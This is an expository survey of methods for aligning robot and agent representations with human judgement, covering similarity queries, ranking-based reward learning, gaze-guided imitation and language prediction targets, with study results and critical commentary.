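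Preferences show which behaviour a person thinks is better for one purpose, but they can obscure the features involved. For example, a person might give equal weight to height above the table and distance from the laptop. A trajectory with height 2 and distance 0 then earns the same reward as one with height 0 and distance 2, so an encoder trained on this person's choices can map both to the same vector. A similarity query would reveal that the two are very different. Preferences also carry no information about a feature that the current task ignores, even if a later task depends on it. Similarity answers don't reveal which trajectory is better, so the robot still has to ask about preferences. The hope is that it can learn more from each preference answer.

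### Testing similarity queries on robots

Bobu and colleagues first tested this hope with simulated people in two environments. One was a five-by-five grid with a laptop and two obstacles, where 19 numbers described each trajectory. The other was a simulated robot arm at a table with a laptop and a person, where 2,037 numbers described each trajectory. Four features mattered in each environment. For the arm, they were its height above the table, whether it held objects upright, and its distances from the laptop and from the person.

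The encoder learned from between 100 and 1,000 similarity answers. The researchers compared it with four alternatives:

- a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct trajectories without any human input
- an encoder trained on one simulated person's preferences, with equal weight on every feature
- an encoder trained on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people with different rewards
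- a random embedding, which is a network with its initial random weights

The encoders trained on preferences received as many answers in total as the one trained on similarity. The researchers measured how well each representation captured the four true features by fitting a linear probe and recording its error on new trajectories. They also trained reward models for 20 new preferences on top of each representation, using 10 to 190 preference answers per model, and measured how often these models predicted new choices correctly.

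With 1,000 answers, the similarity-trained encoder did best on both measures in both environments. It needed that many answers only in the arm environment, where with 100 it predicted preferences no better than the random embedding.

More surprisingly, the random embedding often beat the encoders pretrained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that those encoders learned features that merely correlated with the training preferences, and that starting with the wrong features is worse than starting with none. Spreading the answers over more people did not reliably help. When 50 people gave 20 answers each, for a total of 1,000, the resulting encoder predicted the true features in the grid less well than the random embedding did.

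These simulations favoured similarity queries, because the simulated person computed the four true features and always picked the closest pair. A more demanding study used ten people, most with a technical background. Each person answered 100 similarity queries about the simulated arm, with only height and distance to the laptop as features, and the researchers trained one shared encoder on all 1,000 answers. Each person then received a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that the robot should stay above, and answered 100 preference queries about it.

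The shared encoder's probe error was about half that of a random embedding, and its reward models predicted people's choices significantly better (p = 0.025). The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. It was nearly the same for people whose similarity answers the encoder hadn't trained on, so one group's answers may work for other users.

Some participants struggled to decide when both features changed at once. Suppose $B$ differs from $A$ only in height and $C$ differs from $A$ only in distance to the laptop, by equal amounts. Whether $A$ is more like $B$ or $C$ then depends on which feature the person considers more important, which is close to a preference. Similarity judgements may therefore be less independent of the task than the method assumes. Participants also said that the flat view of a three-dimensional scene sometimes misled them. Because the researchers had explained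 beforehand which two features mattered, the study could not show whether similarity queries uncover features that people cannot name.

### Fitting a camera-based robot to rankings

SIRL works on lists of positions and angles. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, extended the idea to video with a method called representation-aligned preference-based learning (RAPL). It starts from an image encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs and retrains only the last layer, which outputs 32 numbers per frame. A person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst. The method takes the best one, $i$, as a reference and assumes that the middle one, $j$, resembles it more than the worst one, $k$, does:

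$$P = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with closeness to the best video in place of reward. Although it uses triplets, the question is about preference, so the resulting space reflects what matters for one person's version of one task and lacks the generality that SIRL aims for.

The distance $d$ between two videos comes from optimal transport, a method that pairs up their frames at the lowest total cost. The same calculation later supplies the reward. The system compares the robot's video with a demonstration that the person likes, and the reward for the frame at time $t$ is

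$$r_t = -\sum_{t'} c_{t,t'}\,\mu_{t,t'}$$

where $c_{t,t'}$ is the distance between the robot's frame $t$ and the demonstration's frame $t'$ in the fitted space, and $\mu_{t,t'}$ is the share of the pairing that links them. Take two videos of two frames each. If the robot's first frame is at distance 0.1 from the demonstration's first frame and 0.8 from its second, and the robot's second frame is at distances 0.9 and 0.6, the cheapest pairing is first with first and second with second. Each pair has a share of one half, so the rewards are −0.05 and −0.3. The robot loses more reward in the second frame, where it departs further from the demonstration in the respects that the rankings taught the encoder to represent.

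All the human feedback therefore trains the encoder, and none trains a separate reward network. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With RAPL's reward, learned from 150 simulated rankings, the robot succeeded in about 70% of attempts, as good as with the true reward. With a network that learned the reward directly from the same rankings, it succeeded in only about 10%, and doubling that network's data helped slightly. RAPL's success rate fell to about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. An encoder trained on videos of one make of arm also worked for another without new feedback. In all these tests, the policy received the true positions of the objects, and only the reward came from images.

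The researchers also mapped which parts of the image influenced each encoder. RAPL's map highlighted the objects and the goal, while the map for direct reward learning highlighted the arm and the background. This supports their explanation only weakly, because a similar map did not reveal that the Pong agent was following the wrong paddle.

A later version of the work, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), used real robots and human rankings. It began with policies that could do three tasks but often did them in ways the user disliked, such as gripping a bag of chips by the middle and crushing it. For each task, the user ranked 20 sets of the robot's videos. The researchers fitted a reward to these rankings, used it to generate 200 synthetic rankings, and adjusted the policy with those. The table gives the share of 15 test arrangements in which the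 user approved of the result.

| Task | Before | 100 human rankings, used directly | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct reward learning, 20 rankings | Direct reward learning, 60 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Place a fork in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pick up chips by the bag's edge | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that RAPL needs a fifth of the human feedback, which matters because collecting 200 rankings for one task took them about a day. The claim holds best for the cup and the chips. On the fork, RAPL did worse than the 100 human rankings. With 15 arrangements per task, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts. For the chips, an encoder fitted to demonstrations without any rankings also scored 0.6, so much of that gain may come from matching a good demonstration.

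Good demonstrations are not always available. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) tests triplets like RAPL's and other uses of human feedback on videos of varying quality from agents with different bodies. Methods that used feedback about quality often learned rewards that carried over to a new body, but they did worse than methods trained only on good demonstrations.

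### Triplets from what people choose to try

Answering hundreds of similarity queries is tedious and does not itself help users get the robot behaviour they want. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) therefore took triplets from the options people explored while customising a robot. In their study, 25 people designed signals for a small home robot that finds lost items, by choosing a video for its screen, a sound and a head movement. An interface displayed up to 100 options at a time, and people tried the ones that interested them. Two options that a person tried and one that they ignored form a triplet, as do two ignored options and one tried. The researchers trained the encoder on these triplets with the same loss as SIRL. Each person tried about 73 options, at nine seconds each, whereas picking a favourite out of three took 27 seconds.

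The researchers tested the features on rankings by 42 other people. The features combined with an autoencoder predicted choices of videos and sounds best, but a random network did equally well for head movements. When the reward had to be linear, some version of the method learned people's preferences best in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the method won only one of these without an autoencoder.

Head movements for fear and excitement involve nearly the same joint angles, so an autoencoder places them close together, although people read them very differently. Triplets from people's choices can push them apart, but these triplets are harder to interpret than answers about similarity, because people may try two options for unrelated reasons.

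Distances in a representation can also help a robot choose its questions. People rank behaviours inconsistently when the behaviours look alike. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that generates many candidates near the current best guess, groups them into clusters, and shows the user the centre of each cluster. In simulations with 32 features, the estimated preferences had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 to the true ones (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.37 for a method that chose questions only for their expected information. With four features, the other method was more accurate, at 0.93 against 0.88. The clustering method relies on distances in the representation matching the differences people see. Similarity training aims to produce such distances, but the simulations used other representations, including one from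 a random network, so they do not test the two methods together.

### Human similarity in large vision models

A robot's camera encoder often starts as a general vision model, and the images such a model represents as similar aren't automatically the ones people find similar. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared image classifiers with people who picked the odd one out of three pictures. Larger classifiers were more accurate at classifying images, but their odd-one-out choices were not consistently closer to people's.

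Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, present AligNet, a method for generating many human-like similarity judgements from a limited set of human ones. They first fitted a linear transformation of a large vision model to people's odd-one-out choices among pictures of 1,854 objects. This "teacher" matched the human choices 61.7% of the time, close to the estimated ceiling of 66.7% set by disagreement between people. They then used the teacher to label a very large number of new triplets from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and fine-tuned other vision models to reproduce its labels and its uncertainty about them. The work has since appeared in *Nature* (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, *When AI “thinks” like us*).

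Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the result by collecting new judgements from 473 people. The largest change was in comparisons between broadly different categories, where the original models matched the majority answer 36–57% of the time and the fine-tuned ones 66–69%. Guessing would give 33%. One original model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and fine-tuning moved the lizards towards other animals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that handles both text and images, did about as well as the better original vision models and clearly worse than the fine-tuned ones.

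Muttenthaler and colleagues tested AligNet on image tasks, not in an agent. An object's category may also be the wrong thing for a robot to represent. For someone carrying coffee, a laptop has more in common with a paper manuscript than with a metal baking tray, because a spill could ruin the laptop and the manuscript.

### What kind of meaning a similarity space has

A vector in a similarity space gets its meaning from its neighbours, whereas a unit in a concept bottleneck has a meaning of its own, such as "the door is open". A designer can inspect a similarity space by checking which known behaviours the robot places closest to a new one. In a simplified version of the SIRL grid, one trajectory kept well away from the laptop and held the cup on its side. Its nearest neighbours also did both, even when their paths looked different. A person could see from such examples that the robot has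 grouped behaviours sensibly, without knowing what any coordinate measures.

Correcting the robot is harder because its representation has no unit for distance to the laptop that a person could overwrite. It also has no list of named features that a person could edit with a sentence, as they can in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*. Someone would first have to label a quantity in some examples and fit a linear map from the representation to that quantity, as the SIRL experiments did with their probes.

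Using a single space also assumes that similarity is fixed, which psychologists have long doubted. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts that Amos Tversky rejected distance as a model of similarity in 1977, because people's judgements depend on context and can be asymmetric. They may judge $A$ to be more like $B$ than $B$ is like $A$, but distance is the same in both directions. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can still match human judgements very well if each dimension gets a weight that depends on the context. For the robot, distance to the laptop might get a large weight when the mug is full and almost none when it is empty.

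Such weights make the choice of axes important again. If one coordinate is distance and another is tilt, a robot can ignore distance by giving it a weight of zero. If the coordinates are instead the rotated pair $u$ and $v$, which each mix distance and tilt, no choice of weights removes distance and keeps tilt. Similarity answers from several contexts could in principle identify the right axes, because only with those axes would a simple change of weights explain all the answers. AligNet does not attempt this, and Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their models do not account for context and that people's representations may also differ between individuals and cultures.

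## Gaze and marked image regions as guides to what matters

Similarity queries take time that a person could have spent demonstrating the task, but an eye tracker can record the person's gaze during the demonstration, for example while they steer a car or a robot arm. This record can help separate the reasons for an action from things that merely accompany it.

### Braking because the brake light is on

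*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy that learns to drive by copying a person. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on. This matches the demonstrations well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the policy itself brakes. If someone covers the dashboard, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians. Causal confusion is the mistake of treating something that accompanies the expert's action as its cause. This kind of spurious correlation is common in imitation learning because the effects of past actions appear in what the agent sees next.

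Testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem. De Haan and colleagues printed the player's previous action as a small number on the Pong screen. Policies trained with the number predicted the expert's actions better than policies trained without it, but scored lower in play. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a policy given the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one without them but had about twice as many collisions.

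Their remedy was to train one network to act on any subset of the features, run it with different subsets, and keep the features that led to high reward. In two simple control tasks, this found the true causes within tens of episodes. However, the method depends on having features that separate causes from irrelevant quantities. When they rotated the features of one task so that each number mixed the two, the reward fell from −137 to −145. The method also requires letting wrong policies act, which would be too dangerous on a public road.

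Gaze can break the tie without such trials. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian normally looks at the pedestrian and not at the brake light, so the two explanations fit the actions equally well but only one fits the gaze. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, state the assumption behind this:

$$P(g \mid \text{do}(s,t)) = P(g \mid \text{do}(s,t'))$$

Here $g$ is the gaze, $s$ the factors that matter and $t$ those that don't, and "do" means setting them by hand. Changing only the irrelevant factors should leave the gaze unchanged. They prove that a policy whose internal features can be computed from the gaze alone is also unaffected by irrelevant factors. But such a policy would have too little information to drive, because a driver may look at the same spot whether the traffic light is red or green. The encoder must therefore carry more information than the gaze, so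 the proof no longer applies.

### Marking regions and altering the rest

*Explanation Augmented Feedback in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and Kambhampati, 2020) describes EXPAND, an early method that uses boxes drawn on the image instead of gaze. It is designed for a trainer who watches some of the agent's attempts, labels actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around the parts of the image that matter. The program then makes several copies of the image and blurs everything outside the boxes by a different amount in each copy.

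Two losses use these copies. One requires an action labelled "good" to remain the agent's best choice in every copy, and an action labelled "bad" to remain worse than the alternatives. The other compares $Q(s,a)$, the agent's estimate of the total reward after action $a$, between the original image $s$ and each of the $g$ blurred copies $\tilde s_i$:

$$L = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\big|Q(s,a)-Q(\tilde s_i,a)\big|$$

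$A$ is the set of actions. If the agent values braking at 5 in the original image but at 2 once the dashboard is blurred, the loss penalises the difference of 3. An agent that gave every action the same value everywhere would also have zero loss, so the researchers gave this term a small weight of 0.1.

EXPAND was tested on Pong and on Taxi, a grid world in which a taxi must deliver the right passenger. The table gives the approximate number of steps each agent needed to play well, with the number of feedback labels in brackets.

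| Task | EXPAND | Good/bad labels only | DQN-TAMER, an earlier good/bad method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 130,000 (30,000) | 170,000 (over 40,000) | 180,000 (over 40,000) |
| Pong | 150,000 (under 40,000) | over 250,000 (over 60,000) | 230,000 (over 55,000) |

A trained agent judged the actions and a hand-written program drew the boxes, so no person gave any of this feedback. Marking regions removes only the shortcuts that depend on unmarked parts of the image. In Pong, the program marked the ball and both paddles, so an agent could satisfy the losses perfectly while following the opponent's paddle, the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues later found in Pong agents.

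A longer version of the study, *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), covered five tasks. EXPAND outperformed good/bad labels alone in four and matched them in the fifth. Standard blurring and cropping that ignored the boxes did not help, so the benefit came from knowing where to blur. Agents whose attention maps were trained directly to match the boxes failed to learn a usable policy in any task.

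This version included a small test with human trainers on the driving game Enduro. Software outlined the cars and lanes, so the trainers mostly had to deselect irrelevant ones. In 30 minutes they gave an average of 2,026 labels when they also marked regions, compared with 2,405 when they didn't, and the agents trained with regions performed better. Marking regions therefore took little extra time, at least in a game whose objects a detector can find.

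### Matching the encoder's activity to gaze

Aligning attention directly has worked better in imitation learning, where the expert's actions provide a steadier target than reward does. GABRIL does this with recorded gaze. It first turns the gaze points $(x,y)$ into a mask for each frame $i$:

$$\bar g_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k}\alpha^{|j|}\,\mathcal N\big((x_{i+j},y_{i+j}),\ \gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|}I\big)$$

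Each gaze point becomes a blurred spot of width $\gamma$. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are below 1, spots from neighbouring frames are fainter and wider. For the Atari games, $\alpha$ was 0.7, so a gaze point two frames away had a weight of 0.49. The sum includes later frames because people often look at an object shortly before it becomes important. Quick jumps of the eye are too brief to add much to the sum.

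The training loss adds a gaze term to the ordinary imitation loss $L_{BC}$:

$$L = L_{BC} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert\phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i\big\rVert_F^2$$

The encoder $\psi$ turns image $o_i$ into a coarse grid with many numbers in each cell. The function $\phi$ averages the absolute values in each cell, rescales the results to sum to 1 and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The loss is the squared difference between this enlarged grid and the mask $g_i$ (scaled between 0 and 1), averaged over $N$ frames and $M$ pixels. This trains the encoder to be most active where the person looked.

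Banayeeanzade and colleagues used an eye tracker to record players' gaze during 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of driving in the CARLA simulator. They discarded episodes in which the player was distracted or performed poorly. They tested the Atari agents on the ordinary games and on versions that displayed the previous action, as de Haan and colleagues had done. The table gives the average improvement in score over plain imitation.

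| Method | Ordinary games | Previous action displayed |
|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Random dropout of activations, guided by gaze | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| Predicting the gaze point along with the action | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| Randomly hiding whole objects, without gaze | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL with gaze-guided dropout | 22.7% | 32.7% |

In the ordinary games, a method that used no gaze did as well as GABRIL. Gaze had a clear advantage only when there was a misleading cue to ignore. Even then, gaze did not fully solve the problem. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL scored lower with the previous action displayed than plain imitation did without it.

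In CARLA, GABRIL improved on plain imitation by 8.2% on routes from the training set and 8.5% on new ones. The paper's headline figures of 179% for Atari and 76% for CARLA compare GABRIL's gain with the gains of other methods, so they are not increases in score. Unlike some earlier methods, GABRIL needs no gaze data at test time. In the two games where the researchers varied the amount of gaze data, it still performed reasonably well with only 20% of that data.

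### Gaze in large robot models

The same idea now works on large pretrained robot models, which divide each image into patches and give each patch an attention weight. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, recorded 20 people giving 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks with a remotely controlled robot. Their loss compares the share of gaze on each patch, $G_j$, with the model's attention, $S_j$:

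$$L_{\text{attention}} = \lambda\sum_j G_j\log\frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

Suppose an image has two patches, and 80% of the gaze falls on the one with the cup. The loss, before it is multiplied by $\lambda$, is 0 if the model also puts 80% of its attention on that patch, 0.19 if it puts 50% there and 0.83 if it puts 20% there.

Over 18 real tasks with 100 attempts each, gaze training raised the average success rate of the model π0.5 from 48.1% to 58.6%. In half of the attempts, the researchers had moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors. These changes lowered success by 15.5 percentage points without gaze training and by 16.5 with it, so gaze training improved the robot's performance but did not make it less sensitive to changes in the scene.

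The gaze loss also needs a small weight $\lambda$. On six of the tasks, the success rate was 59.5% without gaze and 73.5% with $\lambda = 0.001$, but 58.0% with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 38.0% with $\lambda = 10$.

### Noise, and gaze that follows the gripper

One reason to keep the loss weak is that gaze serves several purposes. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, had people move cutlery with their own hands and with various robot-like devices. When using their hands, people looked mainly at the fork or the cup it was going into. When they steered a robot arm by moving a second arm, they looked at the gripper more often, probably because they could not feel where it was. Such gaze is of little use to the robot, which can already locate its gripper from its joint sensors.

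The researchers then trained policies on the same robot demonstrations but with gaze models from different devices. They disrupted the parts of the image away from the predicted gaze point. In scenes with distractors, the robot picked up the fork in 18.8% of attempts without gaze, 68.8% with the gaze model from natural handling, and 0% with the one from remote control of the arm. Each condition had only 16 attempts, but the differences are large. People looked more at the task objects when told to.

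Pani and colleagues also used a remotely controlled arm, and their gaze data helped. But they only nudged the model's attention, whereas Ishida and colleagues disrupted much of the image, which makes a wrong gaze point more harmful. *GazeAct* has its own source of noise, because people saw one camera view at a time and the system had to work out the matching point in the others. This failed 20–30% of the time for wrist cameras, and the system then used a spot at the centre of the image. In a separate test, training with only central spots gave a lower success rate than training without gaze (55.5% against 59.5%).

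### What a location leaves out

Even perfect gaze data shows only where and when a person looked. If someone carrying a mug glances at a laptop, the robot cannot tell from the glance whether to keep away from the laptop or put the mug beside it. It also cannot tell whether the person looked because of the laptop's position, its open lid or the fact that it is electronic. Ishida and colleagues note that the same kind of fixation can serve different purposes, such as finding the next object, guiding the hand or checking an object's state. People also notice things at the edge of their vision, and they may feel a mug tilt without looking at it.

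Gaze therefore cannot distinguish between two explanations that involve the same place. In the feeding task of Tien and colleagues, the learned reward used the signed difference between spoon and mouth as if it were the distance between them. Someone watching the spoon and the mouth would produce the same gaze record for either quantity.

Some misleading cues have no specific location in the image. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes the copycat problem, in which a policy that sees recent observations learns to repeat its previous action. A driving policy can infer its previous action from the motion of the road, which is where the driver is looking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that GABRIL does not address this problem.

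### Without an eye tracker

Most robot data sets don't include gaze, so *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) used a pretrained model to predict it from video. The 64 most-viewed regions overlapped by 82.3% between the predictions and the real gaze of people watching the same simulations. Training on predicted gaze raised average success on four sets of simulated tasks from 82.0% to 90.8%. In the later comparison on six real tasks in *GazeAct*, predicted gaze gave 67.2% success, about halfway between the rates with no gaze and with real gaze.

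A vision-language model can also choose the regions. In *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), the model lists the objects in a demonstration and then picks those that mattered for the expert's action. On GABRIL's driving data, this raised the driving score on new routes from 12.2 to 30.2. It also beat every gaze-based method, including GABRIL, but by only about two points, which is less than the standard error. With distracting objects in the background, a real robot arm trained this way lifted a carrot in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for plain imitation.

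The model evaluates each stretch of video from its first frame, so it can miss a pedestrian who steps onto the road later. It also gives a general idea of what matters, whereas gaze comes from the person whose task it is.

*ActGaze* (2026) doesn't need people to judge which parts of an image are relevant. It alters parts of the image, measures how much the predicted action changes, and trains the model to look at the most influential regions. If the policy already relies on a shortcut, those regions may include that shortcut.

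### More robust or more interpretable?

The evidence for robustness is fairly good where the misleading cue occupies a separate part of the image, such as a number on the screen or clutter on a table, but the evidence for interpretability is much weaker. Banayeeanzade and colleagues support their claim with activation maps from two moments of a drive, in which GABRIL's encoder is active around a bicycle and oncoming cars. But training pushed these maps to resemble human gaze, so the resemblance mainly confirms that the training worked. Also, a faint activation at the brake light could still determine the action if the next layer gave it a large weight.

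Such pictures are the usual evidence in this field. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers typically inspect maps by eye for a few situations. It also cites a study in which Atari agents' attention moved towards human gaze patterns as their play improved. *CAMAL* (2026) criticises a common numerical test that counts attention as correct if its highest point falls in the right region, no matter how much attention falls elsewhere.

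EXPAND has somewhat better evidence, because Guan and colleagues altered the marked regions and measured how the agent's action values changed. Training with the boxes made the values of good actions depend on those regions sooner. This shows that the agent used the regions, but not what information it took from them. Finding that out requires causal tests of individual features. A gaze-trained encoder has no unit labelled "pedestrian ahead" that a person could read or correct.

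## Written descriptions and explanations as training targets

A gaze record can show that a driver looked at a traffic light, but it takes words to convey that the light was red. Several methods train the agent to predict such descriptions while it learns a task. The text is only a training target. The agent doesn't receive it as input, as it might receive a task description, and nobody uses it to edit a list of features, as they might use a spoken correction. After training, the designer discards the part of the network that made the predictions and tests the agent without any text. Any benefit must therefore come from how predicting the text changed the agent's representation and how the policy learned to use it.

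Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, write the training loss as

$$L = L^{\text{RL}}(\theta) + c\,\lVert\hat\psi_\theta - \psi\rVert^2$$

This has the same form as the joint loss for a concept bottleneck, with $c$ as the weight and $\theta$ as the network's parameters. The target $\psi$ is a language model's embedding of the text, and sentences with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The agent computes its prediction of the target, $\hat\psi_\theta$, from its encoder's output.

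Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 if the description mentions a line and 0 otherwise, and half of the descriptions mention one. If the encoder captures nothing about lines, the agent's best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. If it detects lines, the error can fall to zero, so training pushes the encoder to detect them even if the reward alone would not. Unlike a concept bottleneck, this loss does not reserve a unit for lines or make the policy use them.

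### What people expect of a four-by-four board

To test whether such training gives an agent more human-like expectations, Kumar and colleagues first measured what people expect. They used boards of 16 tiles, each red or white. A participant saw a board with one tile hidden and chose its colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. The next participant saw the result with another tile hidden. The researchers ran 100 such chains with 272 people, starting from random boards, and kept the 500 boards that were most probable given people's choices.

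They also needed control boards with similar statistics but no person making the choices. They trained a small neural network to predict hidden tiles on the human boards with over 99% accuracy, then used it in place of the participants to generate the control boards. The human and control boards did not differ significantly in their number of red tiles.

Both sets served as puzzles. The player starts with one red tile showing and has to uncover all the other red tiles while uncovering as few white ones as possible. The score, where lower is better, compares the number of white tiles the player uncovers with the results of a simple rule that picks random neighbours of known red tiles. If the rule uncovers 5 white tiles on average, with a standard deviation of 2, a player who uncovers 3 scores −1.

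People did better on the human boards than on the control boards. The opposite was true of the plain agent, although it had trained only on human boards. It had evidently learned regularities in the training boards, but not the ones people rely on.

The researchers then trained agents with different prediction targets. For one, they paid people to describe the 500 boards in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. They collected 9 to 12 descriptions of each board, at a total cost of $1,844. Another target used a template that listed the row and column of every red tile.

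The remaining targets involved no text. DreamCoder, a system that searches for short programs, found instructions for drawing each board with a pen that can move and turn. One version had only these basic commands, while the other could also save useful sequences as new commands, such as one for a U shape. The target was a vector from the network that guides DreamCoder's search. Another agent predicted the colours of all 16 tiles.

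| Prediction target | Boards on which the agent did better |
|---|---|
| None | Control (p < 0.0001) |
| The board itself | No significant difference (p = 0.252) |
| Templated descriptions | Control (p = 0.0016) |
| Human descriptions | Human (p < 0.0001) |
| Programs with basic commands only | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |
| Programs with learned commands | Human (p < 0.0001) |

The agent trained on human descriptions scored best on the human boards but worse than the plain agent on the control boards (p = 0.021). The descriptions therefore made it better at the patterns people find natural and worse at others.

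### Why the controls point to abstraction

The templates contain everything needed to rebuild a board, and the same language model embedded them, but training on them did not produce the human pattern. Training on programs with learned commands produced it without any text. The two successful targets, human descriptions and programs with learned commands, both use abstraction. A person may write "U shape" where the template lists seven tiles, and a learned command shortens a program in the same way. Boards with short human descriptions also tended to have short programs, but only when DreamCoder could learn new commands.

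The templates may also have failed because a language model trained on ordinary sentences embeds lists of coordinates poorly. Comparing the two versions of the programs avoids this problem, since the same kind of network processed both. The difference between them is one of degree, though, because agents trained on the basic programs also scored somewhat better on the human boards. Another control used vectors from a network that had only learned to fill in hidden tiles. These vectors improved play on both kinds of board but did not produce the human pattern, so the pattern doesn't result from training on just any network's vectors.

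Abstraction may not fully explain why language helps. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, modelled how people guess a hidden rule from a few example numbers. His system expressed its candidate rules in English throughout, not only during training. When he replaced English with Python code, the system's predictions matched people's judgements significantly less well, even after tuning on human data. English may therefore favour the rules people find natural in a way that general-purpose code does not.

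Kumar and colleagues' evidence about the agents is all behavioural. They compared the similarity structure of the target vectors for three boards, but did not examine the features in the agents' own encoders. An agent that had learned only that red tiles tend to continue in a straight run would also do well on many human boards, even with no feature for a U shape, so human-like behaviour is only indirect evidence of human-like features. A more direct test would be to fit a linear probe for U shapes to the encoder, then alter that feature and check whether the agent chooses different tiles.

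### Explaining which property matters

Unlike a description of the board, an explanation can connect an agent's choice to its result. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, tested this with simulated agents that had to pick the odd one out of four objects. In one example, one object is green and the rest are purple, while each shape, texture and size is shared by two objects. The agent has to compare all four objects to find the unique one.

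During training, the agent predicted program-generated sentences word by word. Some named the relevant properties of the object in front of it, and others explained why its choice had been right or wrong. Agents trained this way learned to solve the task more than 90% of the time in both a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional world. Without explanations, agents stayed close to chance in the three-dimensional world. In the two-dimensional world, they learned to use position and partly colour, but largely failed to learn shape and texture.

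In a second experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent could earn full reward by using any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations favoured colour. Those trained on explanations that mentioned only shape chose by shape more than 85% of the time, and the same held for colour and texture. The rewards were identical in every case, so the differences came from the explanations.

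This test gives better evidence about features than a high score would, because it puts the candidate properties in conflict. It shows that the agent's choices depend on shape, but not how the network represents shape or whether any single unit represents it. Each condition also had only three training runs.

In the third experiment, agents had to find out which property mattered. They had three practice trials with a magic wand that could change an object's colour, shape or texture, followed by a test trial worth ten times as much. Agents trained on explanations learned to experiment with the wand and then chose correctly. Agents trained on reward alone did not learn the task.

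Several controls help to explain the effect:

- Explanations drawn at random from unrelated situations gave no benefit.
- Sentences about the right objects that ignored what the agent had done led to slower learning in the basic task and none in the wand task.
- Giving agents the explanations as input did not help. When the explanations were also targets it did harm, probably because the agent could copy them without learning the structure of the task.
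- Having to reconstruct the whole image, which contains far more information, did not replace the explanations.

The benefit of explanations also depended on the task's difficulty. When only position and colour could matter, agents learned just as fast without explanations. These agents started with no knowledge of language, so they needed many repetitions of similar sentences, probably too many for a person to supply by hand.

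### Explanations for the agent and its users

Explanations written to train an agent could also help the people who later use it. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, tried to get both benefits from one model, which places game situations and explanations in a shared space. For a pair at distance $d$, the training loss is $(d-y)^2$, where $y$ is 0 if the explanation fits the situation and 1 if it does not. Training therefore moves matching pairs toward a distance of 0 and mismatched pairs toward a distance of 1. To explain a move, the model finds the nearest explanation in this space.

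The agent receives an extra reward whenever the model finds a meaningful explanation for its move, such as "blocks an opponent's win" in the board game Connect 4. The agent does not predict the text itself. Experts wrote the concepts and sentence templates, and rules matched them to millions of game situations.

The model ranked the right explanation first 88% of the time in Connect 4 and nearly always in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. In Connect 4, the agent needed about 200,000 fewer training samples to reach the same win rate as one rewarded only for the result, although a figure caption gives the difference as about 200 training steps. In Lunar Lander, the agent learned about as well as one with an expert-designed reward, which is unsurprising because the concepts came from that reward.

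The user studies measured how much people's play improved after watching a trained agent. The Connect 4 study divided 75 participants among five conditions. Those who saw the model's explanations improved significantly more than those who saw no information, only the agent's next move, or the move with its estimated value. The Lunar Lander study had 105 participants in seven conditions. The full explanations did not help there, and people improved significantly only when the system both left out less urgent concepts and grouped repeated steps.

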